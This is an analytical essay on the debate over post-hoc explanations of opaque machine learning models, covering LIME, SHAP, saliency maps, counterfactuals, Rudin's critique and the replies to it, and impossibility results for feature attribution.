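# Do post-hoc explanations of opaque models keep harmful machine learning practices in place?

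## Opaque models, post-hoc explanations and the charge against them

Suppose a US bank rejects a loan application because a statistical model puts the applicant's risk of default above the bank's limit. The bank sends a notice with two reasons ticked: "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and "Excessive obligations in relation to income". This wording comes from the sample forms in *Appendix C to Part 1002* by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator of consumer lending. Under the appendix, a lender may not simply tick the closest item on the list if it used some other factor, but it need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

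A bank that adds up points on a scorecard can see the reasons for a decision on the card. Many of the models that lenders, hospitals and courts use are opaque, either because they are too complicated to read this way or because their owners keep them secret. To find out which factors affected an output, somebody has to run a second method on the finished model. A post-hoc explanation is the account of the output that this second method produces.

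In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that post-hoc explanations keep harmful practices in place, and that institutions should use models people can follow instead of explaining opaque ones. The paper, which appeared in a journal in 2019, framed the debate. Defenders of post-hoc explanations reply that even an imperfect one can help people find faults in a model, make better decisions and contest its effects on them.

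### Opaque and interpretable models

An opaque model, which most of the literature calls a black box, is one that turns inputs into outputs in a way people cannot follow. Rudin says a model may be opaque because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend, or because its owner treats it as a trade secret. Even a small model can be hard to explain. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a toy neural network (layers of simple units joined by adjustable weights) to predict law students' first-year grades from three facts about each student. It had only forty units, but hundreds of weights, and its internal state was hard to explain to anyone. Networks that classify photographs can have millions of weights.

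Secrecy makes a model opaque in a different way from complexity. Researchers can see which inputs a complicated public model uses, run it and study its parts, but they may not be able to run even a simple model if it is secret. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use, which on her reading of its documentation would count as interpretable if the owner released it. Secrecy also gives owners a reason to make their models more complicated, since a rival could reconstruct a very simple one from its outputs. Every explanation method described below requires running the model, usually many times, or looking inside it. The owner of a secret model can do that, but outsiders mostly get whatever explanation the owner chooses to release.

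An interpretable model is simple or structured enough that people can follow its own calculation. Rudin sketches one for credit that refuses a loan if the applicant has a short credit history and at least one bad past account, or has at least four bad past accounts, or has a recent delinquency together with a high percentage of delinquent accounts. Anyone refused meets at least one of those conditions, so the bank's letter can quote the actual rule that the model applied. With an opaque model, a second method computes the explanation, which may disagree with the model that produces the decision. How closely an explanation matches what the model actually does is usually called fidelity. This measure can mislead, because an explanation can reproduce nearly all of a model's outputs while relying on different inputs.

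Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, showed that a model's family does not determine whether it is interpretable. On the strictest reading, a person should be able to take the inputs and work through every step to the output in a reasonable time. A long list of rules or a deep decision tree can do worse on that test than a compact neural network. On a looser reading, each part of the model should make sense by itself, but the parts can still mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Interpretability therefore has to be judged for a particular model and a particular reader. Rudin agrees that no all-purpose definition exists, so people can still dispute, in any given case, whether an interpretable alternative was available.

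### How the explanations are computed

Four kinds of explanation come up repeatedly in this debate: LIME, SHAP, saliency maps and counterfactual explanations. All are local, a term that *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) uses for explanations that account for one output rather than the whole model. LIME and SHAP are feature attributions, which give each input a number for its share in the output.

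#### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, started from the observation that a model too tangled to describe as a whole may still behave simply close to one case. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) breaks the case into pieces that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image. It then makes thousands of variants by removing pieces at random, runs the opaque model on each variant, and fits a simple model to the results, with the variants that most resemble the original counting most. Formally, the explanation of a case $x$ is

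$$\hat{g}_x = \arg\min_{g \in G} \bigl[\, \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g) \,\bigr]$$

Here $f$ is the opaque model and $g$ is a candidate from a family $G$ of simple models. The term $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ on the variants, $\pi_x$ is the weight for closeness to $x$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. In the standard version $g$ is a weighted sum with a cap on the number of pieces, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the squared error

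$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where $z$ is a variant and $z'$ is the list of pieces still present in it. The weights in $g$ are the explanation.

One of their examples shows the appeal of post-hoc explanations, which can reveal flaws that an accuracy figure doesn't. A classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject but appeared in 22% of the training posts, nearly always under "Atheism".

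Ribeiro and colleagues also described two ways the method can fail. If the model is strongly non-linear even near the case being explained, there may be no weighted sum that fits it. The pieces can also be unsuited to expressing what the model responds to. For example, no list of present or absent image patches will explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". They suggested measuring how poorly the weighted sum fits the model on the variants and showing users the result.

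#### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their solution from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. In SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) the players are the features, and the payoff is the gap between the model's output for this case and its average output. Write $v(S)$ for the output to expect when only the features in the set $S$ are known. With $F$ the set of all features, the share of feature $i$ is

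$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

When features are revealed one at a time, the expected output can change with each one. The formula gives the change from revealing feature $i$, averaged over every possible order.

In the refused loan example, suppose the model uses only income and debt. The expected risk of default is 0.20 if neither is known, 0.30 if only income is known, 0.40 if only debt is known, and 0.60 if both are known. There are two possible orders for adding them, income first or debt first.

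| Order in which the features become known | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Debt, then income | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The shares add up to 0.40, the distance from 0.20 to 0.60. Income moves the estimate by 0.10 in one order and 0.20 in the other, and its share of 0.15 is the average of the two. The two features together add 0.10 more than the sum of what each adds alone, and the formula splits that extra equally between them. An applicant would be wrong to read the 0.15 as the drop in risk to expect from a better salary, because income doesn't move the estimate by that amount in either order.

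The argument for this split is a theorem by Lundberg and Lee. They proved that, among explanations that take the form of a sum, only this one meets three conditions: the shares add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. LIME with its usual weights does not meet all three. The theorem does not define what it means for a feature to be "not known", so someone has to decide that before computing the shares. A common shortcut fills in the missing values from the training data as if the features were independent. If income and debt in fact move together, the average then includes combinations that few real applicants have. Exact computation is also difficult because the number of subsets doubles with every feature (twenty features give more than a million), so in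 practice software estimates the shares from a sample or by a weighted regression.

#### Saliency maps

A saliency map is an overlay on an image that marks the regions with most influence on the output. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed theirs from the gradient. For an image $I_0$ and a class $c$, such as "dog", the network produces a score $S_c$, and near $I_0$ a straight-line approximation to that score is

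$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Each entry of $w$ measures how fast the score changes with one pixel, and a single backward pass through the network computes every entry. For each pixel, the map shows the largest absolute value across the colour channels. Because the map drops the sign, brightening an image pixel that appears bright on the map could either raise or lower the score.

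Pixel-level maps of this type tend to look much the same whichever class they are meant to explain. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, instead used the network's last convolutional layer, which produces a stack of coarse grids, each recording where in the picture some pattern occurs. Their method weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score over it, adds up the weighted grids, and discards the negative values. On the networks they used, this gave a heat map of 14 by 14 cells to stretch over the photograph. With a cat and a dog in one picture, the map for "cat" covers the cat and the map for "dog" covers the dog. The map highlights the cat's region but is too coarse to show why the network's answer was "tiger cat" in particular.

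#### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the input that would have changed the decision. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that the lender would have granted the loan if the income had been £45,000. They proposed this kind of explanation partly because a company can give it without revealing its model.

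To find one, the program holds the model $f$ fixed and searches over inputs for the point $x'$ nearest to the real case $x$ at which the output reaches the desired value $y'$:

$$\underset{x'}{\operatorname{argmin}}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x'), \qquad d(x, x') = \sum_{k} \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

The search raises $\lambda$ step by step until the output is close enough to $y'$. The distance $d$ is the sum, over all features, of the absolute change in each feature $k$ divided by $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, which measures how widely that feature varies across the population. Summing absolute changes tends to produce answers that alter only a few features, and such answers are easier to put in a letter.

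The explanation depends a good deal on the distance $d$, even for the same student and network. One law student in their data had a grade average of 2.7 and an admission test score of 18.3, and the network predicted below-average marks. With a plain squared distance, the explanation was that the prediction would have risen to average if the student had a grade average of 8.4, which no student has. With each feature rescaled by its spread, it was a grade average of 2.9 and a test score of 34.1.

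Even with a sensible distance measure, one refusal usually has several true counterfactuals. Rudin imagines an applicant who would have qualified either with $5,000 less debt and 50% more in savings, or with a job that paid $500 more a week. Which change is easier depends on the applicant's circumstances, which the lender does not know. A counterfactual that changes the applicant's race is evidence that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

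### The charge and the claims it needs

Rudin argues that explaining opaque models, instead of building interpretable ones, "is likely to perpetuate bad practices". In her view, poor explanations can create false confidence in a model and can satisfy a legal right to an explanation without any change to the model. Institutions therefore keep using opaque models for decisions about bail, credit and medical treatment when they should replace them. This is a forecast, and it will come true only if four conditions hold.

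| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Explanations misdescribe models or leave out what matters | Mathematical proofs; tests on models with faults that researchers planted or already knew |
| Misplaced trust | People who see explanations fail to catch errors, or trust the model too much | Experiments that compare people's decisions with and without explanations |
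| Entrenchment | Institutions and lawmakers therefore keep opaque models in use | Surveys and interviews in organisations; case records; the law on giving reasons |
| Alternative | An adequate interpretable model was available | Comparisons of accuracy on the same task |

These can stand or fall separately, and people on both sides of the debate often argue for one as though it carried the others.

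The charge of infidelity applies to some methods more than others. LIME's weighted sum is an approximation and can be wrong about the model. A counterfactual is easier to check. If running the altered application through the model flips the decision, the counterfactual is true and can be criticised only for what it omits. SHAP values can add up exactly and still mislead a reader about what a change would do, as with the 0.15 for income. Tests on models with known faults can establish whether a method exposes a particular fault, and proofs can show what no method of a given type can do, but neither shows what a loan officer or a doctor does after seeing an explanation.

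Over-reliance means following a model's output when it is wrong, and it depends on how people respond to an explanation as well as on whether the explanation is faithful to the model. A perfectly faithful explanation might increase over-reliance by making a wrong answer sound reasoned. A crude heat map could send a radiologist back to a shadow that she had overlooked. Hatherley and colleagues base much of their defence of post-hoc explanations on this difference between fidelity and effect on users. They point out that human experts also give reasons that do not replicate the process by which they reached a judgement, and that other experts rely on those reasons anyway. They concede that explanations have improved decisions in some experiments and worsened them in others, so an explanation's lack of fidelity is not enough to show that trust is misplaced.

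Entrenchment, the hardest of the four to test, is the continued use of an opaque model that an institution would have replaced, restricted or tested better had nobody accepted an explanation for it. Testing for it requires knowing what the institution would have done otherwise. If a hospital displays saliency maps beside an opaque model, that proves little, since it might have run the same model without them. Accurate explanations could entrench a model too, because they could reassure a regulator just as well as false ones, and perhaps better. Explanations can also give people grounds to reject a model. For example, anyone who saw "Posting" at the top of the list for the newsgroup classifier had a reason to throw the classifier out. Documents and interviews that record why an organisation kept or dropped a model are better evidence about entrenchment than any measurement of fidelity.

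How much the rest of the charge matters depends on whether an adequate interpretable model exists. An adequate model is one that is accurate enough for the task, and establishing that requires validation, which means measuring the model's accuracy and errors on people and places it was not trained on. The newsgroup classifier's 94% accuracy was not validated in this sense, because the test posts came from the same collection as the training posts and shared its quirks. Either kind of model, interpretable or opaque, can pass or fail such a test. If an interpretable model does as well as the opaque one, there is little reason to keep the opaque one, however good its explanations are. If none does, removing the opaque model leaves the bank or the hospital with a less accurate model or with unaided human judgement, and somebody would have to count the errors of each before calling the change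 an improvement.

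## The argument for abandoning post-hoc explanations, and the replies

Rudin's argument begins with a point of logic about explanations and ends with a forecast about institutions. It rests on four premises:

- No explanation of an opaque model can match it perfectly, so every explanation is wrong somewhere.
- An explanation can match a model's outputs while using different features.
- Companies profit from opaque models without bearing the cost of errors.
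- If the law accepts any explanation, nobody is under pressure to replace the model.

Most of the replies come from philosophers and medical ethicists, who argue that explanations can help the people who read them. They say much less about model sellers and the law, although the claim that explanations keep harmful practices in place depends on both.

### Why every explanation is wrong somewhere

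Rudin points out that if an explanation reproduced everything an opaque model computes, it would be equal to the model, and a lender could use the explanation instead. Any simpler explanation must differ from the model on some inputs, and a person looking at a single explanation cannot tell whether their own case is one of those inputs. Babic, Gerke and colleagues make the same point in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (2021).

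This holds for explanations that work as stand-in models, which produce their own output for every case, but not for counterfactual explanations, which can be true of the model and still omit a great deal.

Rudin also objects that even an accurate explanation can be incomplete. She shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost identical. Both may accurately show which part of the picture the network uses, but neither shows how the network uses it. She adds that researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, which makes the method seem more informative than it is.

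In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) turn the premise into a formal dilemma that they call the proxy model paradox. Let $M_1$ be the opaque model and $M_2$ the model that explains it. If $M_2$ is complete and faithful, $M_1$ was already interpretable and $M_2$ is superfluous. If $M_2$ is incomplete or unfaithful, users need an $M_3$ to explain how $M_2$ relates to $M_1$, then an $M_4$, and so on without end.

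The regress argument is weaker than it looks. People can usually read $M_2$, which may be a short weighted sum. They don't know how far it departs from $M_1$, but they can estimate that by running both on the same cases, without a third model.

Several philosophers accept that post-hoc explanations are partly false but deny that this makes them useless. In a 2019 paper that Hatherley and colleagues quote, Andrés Páez observed that scientists learn from models, idealisations and thought experiments that are literally false. Will Fleisher developed the comparison in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), arguing that a method such as LIME can give real understanding in the way an idealised scientific model does. For instance, engineers use the ideal gas law even though it falsely treats molecules as points that do not attract each other.

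But engineers also know when the law fails, for example at very high pressure. A loan officer reading a list of LIME weights seldom knows when they are unreliable. Showing users how well the weighted sum fits the model, as LIME's inventors suggested, would help. This matters most for borderline applications. Afroogh and colleagues note that explanations tend to be least accurate near the model's decision boundary, where a small change in the input flips the output and people are most likely to want an explanation.

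### What 90% agreement means

Rudin gives the example of an explanation model that agrees with the opaque model 90% of the time. She argues that because a tenth of the explanations are wrong, people cannot trust them, and so cannot trust the opaque model either.

The number doesn't measure whether an explanation uses the same factors as the model it explains. In an invented example, a lender has a secret rule that refuses everyone who earns less than £30,000. Two outsiders who don't know the rule each build a model to explain it and test it on the same 1,000 applicants. One model refuses everyone who earns less than £32,000. The other refuses everyone from certain postcodes, where most of the low earners live. Each agrees with the lender on 900 applicants, though only the first uses income.

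| Applicants out of 1,000 | Income model | Postcode model |
|---|---|---|
| Different decision from the lender's | 100 | 100 |
| Same decision, right factor | 900 | 0 |
| Same decision, wrong factor | 0 | 900 |

Neither model is well described as giving wrong explanations a tenth of the time. The 100 disagreements do the least harm, because anyone who can see both decisions can spot the mismatch and discard the explanation. In the remaining cases, the income model is only slightly wrong. An applicant on £25,000 would aim for £32,000 when £30,000 was enough. The postcode model gives a false reason every time it gets the decision right. Both models have a 90% agreement rate, so the rate can't reveal this difference. To find it, someone would have to resubmit an application with only the postcode changed and see whether the lender's decision changed too.

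Rudin's last step, from distrusting the explanation to distrusting the model, does not follow either. Suppose the lender tests its rule on 1,000 old loans and it correctly classifies 850 of them as repaid or not repaid. A different explanation of the rule would not change that result. A bad explanation removes one reason to trust a model. If the lender had no other reason, it should stop using the model, but good test results would be another reason.

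### The right output for the wrong reasons

Rudin thinks that something like the postcode model has already misled the public. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, the risk score that American courts use. Race helped predict the score even after allowing for age and criminal history, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race.

Rudin objects that COMPAS does not appear to be linear, so a linear model could have used race to make up for a pattern in age or criminal history that it could not fit. COMPAS may therefore depend on race only through its correlation with those two factors. Her objection concerns what goes into the score and does not address whether the score's errors fall more heavily on one group. She suggests that researchers call such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

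Lipton worried that developers who choose explanations because users find them satisfying may end up, deliberately or not, with a method that produces plausible but misleading accounts. He compared this to college admissions and hiring, where people have attributed their decisions to "leadership" or "originality" when those words often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works. They give several reasons to expect it in medicine:

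- A change of a few pixels in a scan can produce a very different explanation, which even experts may be unable to account for.
- Doctors, like other people, fit what they see into a story that suits their existing beliefs.
- A device may chain several opaque components together, so an investigator looking into a mistake would have to piece together a partial explanation of each.

They make an exception for researchers who use rough explanations to generate hypotheses and then test them.

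Hatherley and colleagues answer that doctors can gain what they call functional understanding, which includes the ability to predict how a model's output will change when the input changes. They cite an experiment in which explanations improved people's ability to make such predictions. A doctor who can make them knows something about what drives the output and can judge how much weight to give it.

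This is a good answer to the complaint that explanations are only approximate, but a weaker one to the complaint that they use the wrong features. An explanation built on the wrong features gives people no functional understanding. Anyone who believed the postcode model would expect to get the loan by moving house. The defence therefore covers only explanations that pick out the right features, and researchers can identify these only by testing them on models.

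Hatherley and colleagues also argue that explanations help doctors justify decisions to patients. Babic and Cohen (2023) take the opposing view in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, calling post-hoc explanations "insincere-by-design" because the methods need not find the actual reasons for a decision. Hatherley and colleagues reply with the case of a manager who cites a lack of money when rejecting a proposal, but whose real motive is fear for their own role. If money really is short, the stated reason is still a good one for rejecting the proposal. They admit that if the proposer then finds the money, the manager will refuse again.

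A rejected loan applicant is in the same position as the proposer and needs to know what would change the decision. A patient mostly needs to know whether the diagnosis is right, and a sound reason drawn from the scan can help with that even if the network reached the diagnosis another way. The argument from justification is therefore stronger in medicine than in lending.

Even in medicine, something other than the post-hoc explanation may justify the decision. Hatherley and colleagues recommend pairing the explanation with figures on the system's reliability and an "institutional explanation" of who designed the system, what they did to avoid bias and why anyone should trust them. A doctor who can cite good reliability figures already has a justification, and it is unclear how much a heat map adds.

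Their remaining argument is that doctors can be more accurate when they see an explanation with the model's output than when they see the output alone, as radiologists were in one experiment. To counter misleading explanations, they propose changing how people work. Software could make doctors record their own judgement before seeing the model's, or wait thirty seconds to see it. This reply depends on the results of experiments on users.

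### The comparison with human reasons

John Zerilli and colleagues, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), asked whether critics hold machines to a standard that people could never meet. Judges and doctors cannot observe how their own brains reach decisions, and they too give their reasons after the fact. Lipton had made a similar point earlier. Hatherley and colleagues also use the argument, and add that human explanations are often biased and encourage overconfidence.

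Afroogh and colleagues accept that people invent reasons. Someone may say they chose a seat for the light when they really chose it because of which hand they favour. But they argue that other people question and correct human accounts, while explanations of models often get no such scrutiny. Hospitals could arrange for that scrutiny, so this is a criticism of how they use explanations rather than of the explanations themselves.

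A better answer to the double-standard objection is that Rudin compares the opaque model with an interpretable one, not with a person. If a bank could use a scorecard that shows its real reasons, the fact that loan officers rationalise too does not justify using an opaque model. The objection matters where nobody has an adequate interpretable model and the alternative to the opaque one is a doctor or loan officer working alone.

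### Profit, secrecy and the duty to explain

Rudin's argument about incentives starts with COMPAS. She says a free model with three rules about age, sex and past offences predicts new arrests about as well as COMPAS, but she sees no clear way to make money from rules that anyone can read. A mistake in a complicated score may keep someone in prison years too long without any loss to the company that built it.

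Her other example is from the 2018 California wildfires, when Google displayed air-quality ratings from the company BreezoMeter. The company's model rated the air "good" while other models showed it was dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. The model was secret, so outsiders could not find out what had gone wrong. Rudin compares these companies to the credit rating agencies that misjudged mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis.

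Her examples show that sellers have a motive for secrecy, but they are poor evidence that explanations keep bad models in use. She does not claim that any court kept COMPAS, or that Google kept BreezoMeter, because of a post-hoc explanation. The only post-hoc explanation of COMPAS she discusses is ProPublica's, and ProPublica used it to criticize the score.

Companies do not always need a complicated model to make a profit, either. Lipton notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, uses logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, and that FICO gives interpretability as a reason.

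Owners also say they keep their models secret to stop people from gaming them. Rudin replies that a score people can game is probably badly designed, since raising a credit score ought to mean becoming a better borrower. But Lipton points out that people can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, which does nothing for their ability to repay. Publishing a model can therefore make it less accurate, at least until someone finds features that are harder to manipulate.

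The conflict of interest extends beyond the sale of software. *Explanations with a Purpose* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2023) describes it as a conflict between those who build a prediction model and those who oversee its use. For example, an insurer may worry that a hospital's model exaggerates patients' risks, or a financial regulator may worry that a lender's model treats some groups unfairly. In such cases the party that knows the model best may not want the overseer to understand it fully, so the overseer learns little by accepting whatever explanation that party offers.

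Rudin makes a similar complaint about European data protection law. She reads it as entitling people to an explanation of an automated decision without making clear whether the explanation has to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. Lipton had already asked how anyone could prove such an explanation correct "and not merely appeasing". He thought a useful explanation would need to make falsifiable claims, and the person affected would need a way to get the decision changed if those claims were false.

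In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), the technology law scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued that the search for a right to an explanation could distract people from more useful parts of the same law, such as the right to have data erased and the duty on organisations to assess risks in advance. They also warned of a "transparency fallacy", because individuals rarely have the time or expertise to use the information they receive.

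Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, likewise see a persistent gap between a meaningful legal right and what machine learning can deliver. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that this gap affects people who appeal, because anyone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation that a different system produced. A lender could admit that the explanation was wrong and still stand by its refusal of the loan.

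A legal duty to give reasons could also discourage the use of opaque models. If lenders had to give specific, true reasons, some might find it cheaper to use a simple model than to defend an opaque one. Rudin's premise therefore applies only where regulators accept poor explanations. Whether they do depends on the wording of each law and how strictly it is enforced.

### Rudin's two proposals

Rudin's stricter proposal would ban deploying an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model that performed equally well existed. Selling an opaque model anyway could count as a form of false advertising. Developers would lose the income from licences, so she suggests paying them a lump sum for an interpretable model and releasing it to the public. She expects the ban to rule out commercial models for predicting reoffending, and possibly those for credit scoring. She accepts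 that a ban applied too broadly could discourage companies from useful work.

The weaker proposal would require an organisation that introduces an opaque model to publish how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The organisation would therefore have to try those methods, and anyone could see how much accuracy the opaque model adds.

Both depend on somebody making a serious attempt to build a good interpretable model. Rudin says this is hard, because finding the best small set of rules is a difficult computing problem and many organisations have no analysts trained to build such models. A company that wants to sell an opaque model also has a reason not to try hard. Rudin says researchers do something similar when they tune their own methods carefully and rival methods badly. She hopes the risk of criticism would keep companies honest, but a regulator would get a fairer comparison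 by having outsiders build the interpretable model. The regulator would also have to decide how small a difference in accuracy counts as "the same level".

Both proposals depend on accuracy rather than the fidelity of explanations, so a person could reject everything Rudin says about LIME and saliency maps and still support both. The proposals do depend on her claim that switching to an interpretable model often doesn't reduce accuracy.

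### Validation in place of explanation

A third group agrees with Rudin that post-hoc explanations are unreliable, but would keep opaque models and require better evidence that the models work.

Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma, in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), argued that evidence that a model is reliable can give a doctor good grounds for believing its output, even when nobody can follow how the model works. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), recommended thorough validation, both where developers built the model and elsewhere, and advised against requiring explanations for clinical use.

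Babic and colleagues apply the idea to regulation. They want the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to assess how a device performs when its intended users operate it, and to require clinical trials for at least some of the riskier devices. They report that by 2021 most devices of this kind had reached the market by a route that required only substantial equivalence to a product already on sale, usually with no trial. Explanations would also entrench harmful practices if they reassured a regulator enough to let an untested device through.

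These critics would also let doctors and patients check what the model would output if some of the inputs were different. This is close to what a counterfactual explanation does automatically, so even they keep part of the post-hoc approach.

The comparison with drugs has limits. Lipton describes a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia that rated patients with asthma as lower risk. These patients did die less often in the records, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have given patients with asthma less treatment and put them in danger.

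Testing the model on a second hospital's records would not have exposed the problem if that hospital also treated asthma patients aggressively. A trial of the model in use might have exposed it, but at some risk to the patients involved. Someone who could see how the model used asthma in its predictions could have caught the mistake before any patient was at risk. Validation has to include trials of the decisions people make with a model, as Babic and colleagues propose, but there is still a case for inspecting the model before those trials begin.

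Rudin concedes that a post-hoc explanation can sometimes show what a model relies on. She discusses a network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" in the images, which indicates the type of machine rather than disease. With an interpretable model "or even an explainable model", she writes, the problem would never have gone unnoticed. She may be too confident, but her claim is hard to reconcile with abandoning post-hoc explanations altogether.

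People also want things besides accuracy from a decision. Babic and colleagues imagine a hospital that has too few dialysis machines and uses predictions of kidney damage to decide which patients get one. They argue that patients should be able to know the rule in advance, so the hospital should use an interpretable model even if it is somewhat less accurate. They would use the more accurate model to detect an irregular heartbeat, even if it were opaque.

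### The position papers of 2026

Two position papers from 2026 criticize the research on explanations, and Rudin is an author of the milder one. Afroogh and colleagues, including Marzyeh Ghassemi, want the field to give up explaining opaque models to users. They propose that qualified experts instead verify and certify what models do, so that users can rely on them as patients rely on tested drugs without knowing the pharmacology.

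They extend the argument to systems in which several language models work together and choose their tools as they go. They argue that an explanation produced afterwards cannot reliably reconstruct what such a system did, so operators should keep tamper-resistant logs of every step. Despite the broad title, they object only to explanations meant to win users' trust, and they accept that the same tools help developers find faults.

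Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call for firmer foundations rather than an end to explanations. They used a language model to classify 617 papers on model explanation from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve, and only 11% included a study with users. About 56% claimed to test whether explanations were faithful. The researchers checked a random sample of 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so the percentages are approximate.

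The same paper softens the position Rudin took in 2018, when she wrote that she had yet to find a high-stakes problem that needed a fully opaque model. She and her co-authors still prefer interpretable models where they are feasible. But they say that nobody knows how to build an interpretable version of many modern systems, including large language models, and that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available for understanding these systems. They also praise counterfactual explanations for having a precise goal that other researchers can test, but warn that a counterfactual can still be useless if it requires people to change their age.

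Leonelli thinks language models have removed the choice Rudin offered, because nobody can replace one with a decision tree. His own proposal suggests that the choice partly remains. When someone applies for state benefits, a language model would read the applicant's documents and pass the facts to a Bayesian network, a diagram of conditions and probabilities that experts draw up in advance from the law. The network would calculate whether the applicant qualifies, and the applicant could dispute any single condition in it.

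An interpretable model would then make the decision, as Rudin wanted, and the opaque language model would only read the documents. The language model would still pose a risk, because if it misread the documents, the network would reason correctly from false facts. Leonelli says nobody has yet solved the problem of translating between the two.

### Which premises hold

Two of Rudin's points are true as a matter of logic. A simpler model used to explain an opaque one cannot match it on every input, and matching outputs do not show that the two models reach them in the same way. Together, these points mean that a high agreement rate does not prove that an explanation is true. They do not show that a partly false explanation is useless, or that a model with a bad explanation is a bad model.

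The remaining questions are empirical. Researchers have to measure how often the common methods pick out the wrong features, and whether people make better or worse decisions after seeing the explanations. Supporting her forecast about institutions would take cases in which a company, court or regulator kept an opaque model because it had accepted an explanation, and her 2018 paper contains none. Her two proposals require much less evidence, because they depend on how often an interpretable model can perform as well as an opaque one.

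## What can be proved about explanations of arbitrary models

Suppose a lender's score depends only on income, and income falls into three equally common bands, coded -1, 0 and 1. Model A gives everyone a score of 50. Model B gives 50 plus 10 times the band, and model C gives 50 minus 10 times the band. An applicant in the middle band scores 50 under all three models, and 50 is also the average score under each. With a single feature, the SHAP value is the applicant's score minus the average score, so income's SHAP value for this applicant is 0 in all three models.

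| Model | Low band | Middle band | High band | Average | SHAP value of income, middle band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 0 |

If the applicant moved up one band, the score would stay at 50 under model A, rise to 60 under model B and fall to 40 under model C. Someone who knows only the score and the SHAP value cannot tell which of these would happen. The SHAP values are correct, so computing them more carefully would not help.

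If a test shows that a SHAP explanation misled someone, another method might still have done better. A proof can cover every method with certain properties, including methods nobody has invented yet, so it can show whether a limit applies to only one method or to the whole approach of explaining outputs one at a time.

### Attributions that are no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of the three-band example. Their theorem applies to methods that meet two conditions:

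- **Completeness:** the features' shares add up to the gap between the model's output for this case and its average output over a baseline, such as the training data.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the share it would get if its function were the whole model.

SHAP meets both, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the case being explained.

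The theorem also has two conditions. First, the feature must be free to vary within a range around the applicant's value, and some of the baseline must lie outside that range. Second, the family of possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with a few straight-line pieces further away, as neural networks of moderate size are.

The user's task is to decide between two descriptions of how the output responds when one feature changes a little, for example "it rises" and "it falls". Specificity is the probability of recognising the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the same for the second. Both are worst cases over all the models in the family. For any way of reading the attributions,

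$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A user who ignores the explanation and flips a coin gets 0.5 for each, which reaches this limit. The result applies to an applicant who asks whether to raise or lower a feature, and to a hospital that asks whether a model responds to a watermark on an X-ray.

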